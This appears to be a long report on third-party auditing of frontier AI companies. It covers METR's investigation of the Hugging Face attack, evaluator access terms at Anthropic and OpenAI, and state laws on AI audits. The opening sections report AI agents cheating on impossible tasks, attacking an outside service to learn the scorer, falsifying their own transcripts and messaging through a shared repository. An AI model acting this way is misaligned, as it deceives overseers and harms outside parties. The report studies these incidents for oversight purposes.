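METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how automated analysis performs on a real record too large for people to read. OpenAI had given its agents hacking exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark. Some of the exercises were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked.

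The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, and each agent often directed many others. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

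For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and found that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

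OpenAI had earlier chosen not to reconstruct a fuller record because it would take too long. After the investigators' second draft listed the missing data as a limitation, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI simply searched for agents that used the main message board during the incident, which found the vast majority of them but may have missed a few. In a new check of 100 messages, an analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for six more. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity. That conclusion is reasonable but slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because the Wilson interval for 99 messages out of 100 runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%.

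On the third visit the investigators also learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small and obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. Any auditor who relies on logs has to consider whether the agents could have altered them.

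### What the analysis agents got wrong

The investigators published a frank account of their analysis agents' mistakes:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- An attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent that reviewed this didn't make clear that it was deceptive, and another one suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem.
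- A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.
- An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts. A later one found 96 of them but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had set up the message board.

The estimates also depended on definitions. The investigators ultimately estimated that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of deceiving the scorer.

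The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than three people could absorb in the time, and people still had to decide which findings to trust. The investigators ran 12 software searches across the full set of transcripts, but had no time to use much of the analysis from three of those searches.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis created a further problem. About 5% of the attacking agents were the same model, and METR had already found that it cheated unusually often. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* adds that it tried to hide the cheating. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught them. They believed that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but said that the work would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

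### Auditing the automated auditor

An auditor who uses software to reach a finding needs evidence that the software works. The audit file should include the exact versions of the auditor and judge models, their prompts and scenarios, and every run, including discarded ones. After any update, the auditor should run the old and new versions on the same transcripts to see whether the update changes the scores. If a company might withdraw the auditor model, somebody has to preserve a copy so that a second auditor can repeat the work.

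Validation means comparing the software's findings with human judgement. People should grade a sample of logs without seeing the software's verdicts, and the sample has to include logs the software passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose the software checks 100,000 logs, of which 100 are faulty, and it catches 90% of the faulty logs but wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will flag 90 faulty logs and 999 good ones, so only about 8% of the flagged logs will be faulty. The software can still be a great help, because people have to check 1,089 logs instead of 100,000.

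The ten faults the tool missed are much harder to find. If people read 300 of the logs it passed, they have only about a 3% chance of seeing any of them. Planting faults in known locations is more practical, and AuditBench does something similar with whole models. If the tool finds 45 of 50 planted faults, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 79% to 96%. But that rate may not hold for real faults that don't resemble the planted ones.

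METR faced a similar problem because most actions in the transcripts had no recorded time. The investigators used software to estimate the missing times from nearby actions. They tested it by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and comparing it with the estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The known times were clustered together, and the test provided little evidence of accuracy where they were sparse, so the investigators also asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, half of them from between the known times.

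Finally, someone other than the tool's users should inspect it, and an auditor can repeat important searches with a model from a different developer. It also helps if the audited company doesn't control the tool. Petri has moved in this direction. Its documentation, quoted in *Automated alignment evaluations have a place*, now describes it as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute's red team.

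### Specialists and lead auditors

Few organisations have every skill an audit needs. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialists, for example in biosecurity or hacking, and take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope and conclusions. Large professional firms could work with small testing organisations in this way, or several organisations could form a consortium. People who have recently left an AI company could take on narrow technical tasks but shouldn't lead the audit.

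A lead auditor who lacks the specialists' knowledge may accept their results without checking them. Suppose the overall conclusion depends on all four specialists being right, and each has a 95% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the conclusion has about an 81% chance of being sound. The lead auditor can raise that chance by having a second specialist repeat part of the most important work.

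In the worst case, the lead auditor is a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

Specialists can also miss a problem that spans two fields. The agents in the Hugging Face case communicated through a shared repository that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. A specialist in model behaviour might have left the repository to the security team. A security tester might have checked whether outsiders could break into it, but not whether the company's own agents could use it to send messages. The lead auditor has to look for gaps like this, and needs to see the security testers' findings even if the company hired them separately.

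### Relying on earlier audits

Auditors can save time by using earlier work. If another firm tested the security of the company's servers three months ago, the new auditor may not need to repeat every test. But the auditor has to check that the earlier work covered the same systems, that it used suitable criteria, and that the conditions for its validity still hold. Repeating a sample of the tests would show whether the old results are reliable.

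Reusing a finding doesn't raise its assurance level. If an AAL-1 auditor accepted a company's statement that its safeguards are always on, and an AAL-2 auditor copies that finding into a new report, the only evidence for it is still the company's statement. Readers may think two auditors have verified the finding when neither has.

Responsibility can also become unclear when several organisations investigate the same event. OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face attack and said it had worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding. METR's findings informed that account, but METR's investigators didn't see it before publication or confirm its claims. They also didn't assess the full extent of the security breach, the safeguards or OpenAI's planned repairs. A reader who saw all three names could easily assume that METR had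 endorsed the whole account. When an audit has several contributors, its report should state who checked each conclusion, which earlier findings the lead auditor accepted without repeating the work, and who is responsible for any errors.

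## How can an audit be fair to the company and still independent?

An AI company supplies most of what its auditor works with, including the models, the logs, the people to interview and sometimes the computing power. A careless auditor could drive away the company's customers with a wrong finding or help its rivals by leaking a trade secret. The company can reasonably ask for protection against both, but most protections give it a say before the report is final, which it can use to soften the report.

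### What a company can fairly expect

A company should know the criteria before the test. In the 5% case, if the auditor decides only after reading the six half-finished transcripts that they count as completions, the company fails under a rule it never saw. But a company that helps write the rule can make sure it passes, for example by defining "completes" to mean that every step of an answer works perfectly. The auditor can listen to the company's views on the definition, but should decide alone, before anyone sees a result.

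A company can also expect auditors to test its rivals as hard as they test it. If one auditor makes ten attempts at each task and another makes only one, the first company will probably look worse even if its models are no different. But equal treatment gives companies influence over the audit when each demands the same terms as the rival that was examined most lightly. METR tried to treat several companies alike in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. All the companies had the same right of approval, but a company that approved fewer facts would have given readers less to criticise.

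Trade secrets are harder to handle, because some of them are what the auditor needs to discuss. A new design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down is a valuable trade secret, but it also directly affects whether anyone can monitor the model. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person who knew of the labs' past dealings with evaluators and said that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

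Redactions can remove detail that readers would want. METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates. Readers therefore got the main conclusion with less detail to check it against.

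Companies also need a chance to correct factual errors before publication, since they know their systems better than an outside auditor does. For example, a company should be able to point out that the auditor tested last month's build, which can be checked against a log. A request to change the emphasis can't be resolved that way. "The system completed 15 prohibited tasks" and "The system completed fewer than 4% of prohibited tasks" describe the same result, but a company would much rather publish the second.

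The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how easily one kind of comment leads to the other. According to Reuters, the investigators edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers still can't tell what the report would have emphasised without OpenAI's comments.

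METR handled changes more openly when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the text it had originally received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. Each has an appendix listing the differences, and METR advised readers to rely on the original. Anyone can therefore check how the revisions affected METR's opinion.

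Finally, a company needs somewhere to take a dispute, ideally a panel with no stake in the result. If an appeal stops publication, though, a company could prolong the appeal until it has replaced the audited model. A short deadline would help, as would a rule that the auditor publishes on time and marks the disputed finding. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 don't appear to include a neutral party to settle disputes.

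### How US government auditors handle a reply

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has a well-tested procedure for replies. It is part of the Government Auditing Standards, often called the Yellow Book, which refer to the "views of responsible officials":

1. The auditors give the officials a draft and ask for comments on its findings, conclusions and recommendations, and on any corrective action they plan. Written comments are preferable, but oral ones are acceptable.
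2. The final report includes the officials' written comments or a summary of them.
3. The auditors evaluate the comments. If a comment is valid and has enough evidence behind it, they change the report. If it conflicts with their findings and they disagree with it, they explain why in the report.
4. If the officials refuse to comment or take unreasonably long, the auditors can publish anyway and state that the officials gave no comments.

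Suppose the auditor's draft for the 5% claim counts the half-finished transcripts and treats the crashed tasks as not completed. The result is 21 out of 400, or 5.25%, so the claim fails. The company might make three comments:

| Company's comment | Its evidence | Auditor's published response |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor ran 30 tasks on an old build | Server logs | Correct. The auditor reran them, and the total fell to 20 out of 400. This is exactly 5%, so the claim still fails |
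| The six half-finished answers were harmless | An engineer's opinion | The criteria, fixed before the test, count partial answers. The finding stands |
| "Fails" should read "comes very close to meeting the limit" | None | This is a matter of wording. The auditor made no change |

The company corrects a real mistake, and readers can judge its other two objections for themselves. The auditor also has less reason to give in quietly, because the procedure lets the two sides disagree in public.

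However, the Yellow Book could assume more independence than AI auditors have. The Government Accountability Office has a legal right to an agency's records and will return next year whether or not the agency agrees. An AI auditor who depends on the company's invitation may soften the draft before the company sees it. An inspector could not detect this from the audit file, even if the file held the draft sent to the company and every later change with the reason for it. Those records would only reveal softening made after the company commented.

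AI companies sometimes reply to auditors in public. After METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scripps News adds that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis. Such replies are useful, but readers of the report may never find them, and they don't come with the auditor's response.

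### What an auditor can say when access is refused

Financial auditors use standard wording to report missing evidence. Under ISA 705, the international standard on modified opinions, an auditor gives a qualified opinion if the missing evidence could hide a material error confined to one part of the accounts. The auditor approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of that gap. If the undetected errors could be both material and pervasive, the auditor issues a disclaimer, declining to give any opinion.

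The standard also covers managers who restrict an audit after it has begun. The auditor first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there isn't one, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor instead withdraws where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise issues a disclaimer of opinion.

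The equivalent American standard, the PCAOB's AS 3105, is stricter about restrictions that come from the client. If such restrictions significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily issue a disclaimer. AS 3105 also requires a qualification to refer to the possible effects on the accounts, not to the restriction. An auditor of frontier AI who follows this rule couldn't write "Except for the limits on our access, the safeguards are effective", because a reader wouldn't learn what might be wrong with the safeguards.

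Suppose the company in the 5% case withholds the logs of some crashed tasks, so nobody can tell whether the system completed them. The auditor can work out the best and worst possible results:

| Logs withheld | Completed among the other tasks | Possible result for all 400 | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 of 396 | 3.75% to 4.75% | The claim holds, whatever the logs contain |
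| 20 | 15 of 380 | 3.75% to 8.75% | Nothing about whether the rate is below 5% |

If four logs are missing, the auditor should mention the refusal but doesn't need to qualify the conclusion. If 20 are missing, the equivalent of a disclaimer might read: "The company withheld the logs of 20 tasks. Depending on their contents, the completion rate is between 3.75% and 8.75%. We therefore express no conclusion on the claim that it is below 5%."

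A qualified conclusion suits a broad claim when only a small part of the evidence is missing. Suppose the company says that it followed its release rule for all 12 models it released in a year, but it withholds the records for one released in March. The auditor could write: "Except for any departures that the withheld records of the March release might show, the company followed its release rule during the year." If the company withheld the records for eight of the 12, the exception would cover more releases than the finding, and a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no conclusion, would be more honest.

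The company might instead propose to relabel the work as an AAL-1 audit, which needs less access than AAL-2, so that the auditor no longer has to mention the gap. Under ISA 210, financial auditors may not agree to reduce an audit to a lower level of assurance without a reasonable justification, and avoiding a qualified opinion isn't one. An AI auditor could apply the same rule by stating the level originally agreed and why the audit didn't reach it.

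A credible threat to report a gap can also close it, as the Hugging Face investigators found when their draft mentioned the missing transcripts.

### AEF-1 and the evaluators' minimum conditions

Outside evaluators have begun to set their own terms. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms that companies and evaluators should standardise, and links to early uses by METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

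The Forum published these minimum conditions on 18 September 2026 as an open letter about embedded assessors, the outside evaluators who work inside an AI company. More than 100 people had signed it at first, and Reuters counted more than 200 in October. The letter sets five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.
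2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company takes in several organisations with expertise in different risks, and encourages them to report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. The company can redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
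4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company doesn't punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or otherwise, and their funding continues in such cases.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. This includes candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

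These conditions mostly protect the evaluator, which is understandable because the company already controls the building and the data. They offer some protection for the company's secrets, but don't give the company an explicit right to correct facts or publish a reply. The AI Evaluator Forum states that the list isn't comprehensive, and an evaluator could follow it and also adopt the Yellow Book's procedure. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the terms.

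The exception for intellectual property is the most likely to cause trouble. A company could describe nearly everything about how it trains a model as intellectual property, and the letter doesn't name anyone to judge such claims.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August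 risk report.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the bank examiners regulators station inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company admits the parallel isn't perfect. One important difference is that banks don't choose their examiners.

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

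- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It will also assess OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse models during training.

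The table lists the main terms. Several come from announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and others from Mother Jones. The entries on METR's payment are based on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A dash marks a term that appears in neither the press coverage nor the announcements quoted in it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
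|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Company computers, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems; computing power | Saved versions of the model, samples of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from one training run | Transluce: models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire: "deep access" to models and systems |
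| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything outside the "agreed access"; narrower than METR had proposed | Transluce: anything not approved. Goodfire: — |
| **Contact with staff** | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the closed categories | OpenAI selects the staff | — | Transluce: approved researchers only. Goodfire: — |
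| **Duration** | — | Four months | — | — |
| **Payment** | None, though companies give METR access and tokens | — | None, on the same basis | — |
| **Redaction** | Only in narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR may say publicly whether it was justified | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | OpenAI's standard practice: it redacts confidential information, and assessors may disclose major redactions | OpenAI's standard practice |
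| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with methods, conclusions, limitations and questions Apollo couldn't assess | — | Goodfire: mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

### Did the companies deliver what they promised?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI promised them editorial independence a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had learned how its models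 worked and built a relationship with the company.

That explanation is a better argument for a chance to correct mistakes than for a veto. A new evaluator is more likely to get something wrong, but Anthropic could publish a reply. SecureBio's terms fall short of both Amodei's statement and the Forum's first condition, although Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review. METR's terms are much closer to the promise. The main gap is model architecture, which Anthropic withholds because evaluators may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. Clubic reports that Anthropic aims to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The METR team works separately from METR researchers who have other projects with Anthropic.

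Critics have objected more strongly to OpenAI's terms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest, since its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. But Mowshowitz, who welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, also concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge.

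He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. That refusal is some evidence of independence, but if the work is a paid service, it would be hard to reconcile with the Forum's rule against other significant business.

OpenAI's reasons are partly practical. It gives each assessor the access that the evaluation needs, and it describes the agreements as a first phase. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* quotes the company as saying that embedded evaluations have no established industry standards, and reports that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The article is a weak source and appears to rework an NPR report.

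Protecting intellectual property is a good reason for a company to withhold some documents, but a weaker reason for it to choose the interviewees, because the people it approves also know secrets. An auditor who wants to find out whether managers ignored a warning needs to speak to the person who gave it, and the company may be reluctant to suggest that person.

Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule makes sense when an engineer says that the safeguards are always on, since a financial auditor wouldn't accept that kind of assurance on its own either. But it also applies when an engineer says that somebody switched them off, which gives the company some control over evidence against itself. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain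 how that limits its conclusions.

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, outsiders might soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control. Its four months at OpenAI will show whether partial access is enough to verify the four claims it is assessing.

### Different terms make companies hard to compare

Suppose two companies have each had ten serious safety incidents. One gives its assessor employee-like access, and the assessor finds eight of them. The other limits its assessor to approved staff and selected records, and the assessor finds four. A reader who compares the two reports will think the first company had twice as many incidents, when the only difference is that it gave its assessor more access. If customers and regulators react to the raw numbers, companies will learn to give less access.

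METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI looks like the best opportunity for a comparison, since one organisation can apply the same standards to both, but the scope of that work differs. METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, while at Anthropic it can study risks, incidents and practices across the company. Even if METR used identical criteria, a longer list of problems at Anthropic wouldn't mean that Anthropic was less safe.

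Variation within one company causes similar problems. Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are examining different questions, so OpenAI can reasonably give them different data. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI explains that some investigations need long on-site work with sensitive systems, while others mainly cover public documents or models in use or soon to be. These differences don't explain why publication rights should differ. If one assessor reports freely and another mainly advises the company, readers will see more of the first assessor's subject, whether or not the worst risks are there.

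Assessors could make their reports easier to compare even if their contracts differ. They could agree on a short list of common questions, such as whether the company investigates every serious incident, and state for each whether their access was full, partial or refused. Readers would then compare companies only on questions where assessors had similar access, and would treat a refusal as information about the company.

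### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even generous terms achieve little if employees are afraid to speak to assessors. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the company's investigators named him as Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted for the investigation. Security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

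OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, in which it referred to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described and denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

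The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a proposal on this subject with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI had told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it.

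Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. It may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and a company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. But employees can't see the evidence either. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Any such fear would weaken an audit even if the dismissals were justified, because interviewees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say will probably say less.

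Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would also protect OpenAI, because it could point to the rule that somebody had broken. The rules could name an approved channel for messages, list the subjects that need permission, and let staff answer any other question within the scope of the audit without asking a manager first. Reuters reports that, the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The Forum's minimum conditions also call for candid one-on-one conversations, but they protect only the evaluators from retaliation, not the employees who talk to them.

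## What do laws and voluntary agreements require of auditors?

Anthropic and OpenAI set most of their assessors' terms, and either company could offer narrower terms next year. A law could set the same terms for every developer, but most frontier AI laws only require companies to publish information about their own safety work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts these disclosure requirements in California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act with a new Illinois law that requires independent verification.

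| Text | Dates | Legal force | Outside check | Records and publication | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Signed July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | Binding | Yearly audit by a third party the company chooses | Company keeps the full report while the model is deployed, plus five years, and publishes a redacted copy | No set procedure; the state can sue for violations |
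| **California SB 53** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Binding | None required | Company publishes a safety framework and reports on new models | The state can sue for violations |
| **California SB 813** | Signed September 2026; criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Binding on a state agency, voluntary for AI companies | A company may hire an auditor the state has designated | Auditor reports its methods to the state each year | Nothing for the company |
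| **California AB 1405** | Signed September 2026; registration from 1 January 2029 | Binding on auditors | Only registered auditors may do the audits it covers | Auditor gives the company a report with a signed, dated statement | Nothing for the company; an auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration |
| **New York RAISE Act** | In force from 1 January 2027 | Binding | None required | Similar to SB 53 | The state can sue for violations |
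| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Act binding, Code voluntary | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions; the European Commission can evaluate models itself | Company keeps records and reports to the EU's AI Office | The Commission can order changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines |
| **White House accord** | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |

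### Illinois: an audit every year

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. Illinois took much of the Act from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but neither requires a yearly independent audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

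The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the fee depend on the result. But the company chooses the auditor and can replace a strict one the following year.

The audit criteria are the Act's requirements, which include that the company follow its framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, but the company decides what to promise on each. Suppose it promises to release a system only if the system completes fewer than 5% of prohibited tasks. The auditor would check whether the company kept that promise, not whether the limit was strict enough.

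The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The Act defines neither term. If the limit was 5% of the tasks and the system completed 5.25%, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and another might call it a material deviation.

The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, this phrase normally refers to the rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover how to test a safeguard.

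### What an Illinois auditor can see and keep

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It isn't clear whether "materials" includes access to run the model. An auditor who could only read documents couldn't rerun any of the 400 tasks.

The company may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they could leave the audit file nearly empty. In the 5% case, the auditor might read the half-finished transcripts in a locked room and leave with only a short description of them. The following year's auditor would have to ask the company for the originals, which the Act doesn't require it to keep. The Act's retention rules cover the audit report and any information the company redacts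 from published documents.

The report must describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, name everyone who worked on the audit, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Readers can therefore learn who reached each conclusion and roughly how, but may not be able to trace those conclusions to the evidence.

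Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The company sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, so the state doesn't automatically see more than the public does. The Act gives officials no explicit right to obtain unredacted reports, but it exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

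### What happens after a bad finding in Illinois

The auditor has to explain each material deviation and include any recommendations, but the company has no explicit duty to adopt them. A bad finding doesn't automatically lead to a fine, a new audit or a pause in the use of the model. However, a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so the attorney general could use the report as a starting point for a lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for the companies the rule covers, since they all have more than $500 million in revenue.

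The company has no statutory right to comment on a draft or publish a reply with the report. It will probably get both rights by contract, since it hires the auditor. The contract could give the company more influence over the report's wording than a public procedure would, and readers might not know.

Employees who speak to the auditor have less protection. The Act protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a danger, but not if they tell only the outside auditor. An engineer who told the auditor that somebody had switched off a filter would have to rely on other whistleblower laws. After the dismissals at OpenAI, some employees might decide not to speak to the auditor.

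### California: who may call themselves an auditor

California's SB 53, which Illinois partly copied, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that they follow it. Instead, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Developers and members of the public can report serious incidents to the same office.

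*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Its writers know the subject closely, and some now have a stake in it, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

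The report also lists the level of detail in frameworks among California's early choices. That choice may affect auditors in Illinois, because a company will probably write a single framework to satisfy several states, and a vague framework would give those auditors little to check.

Two more California laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, deal with auditors. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). They may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but not if it depends on the result.

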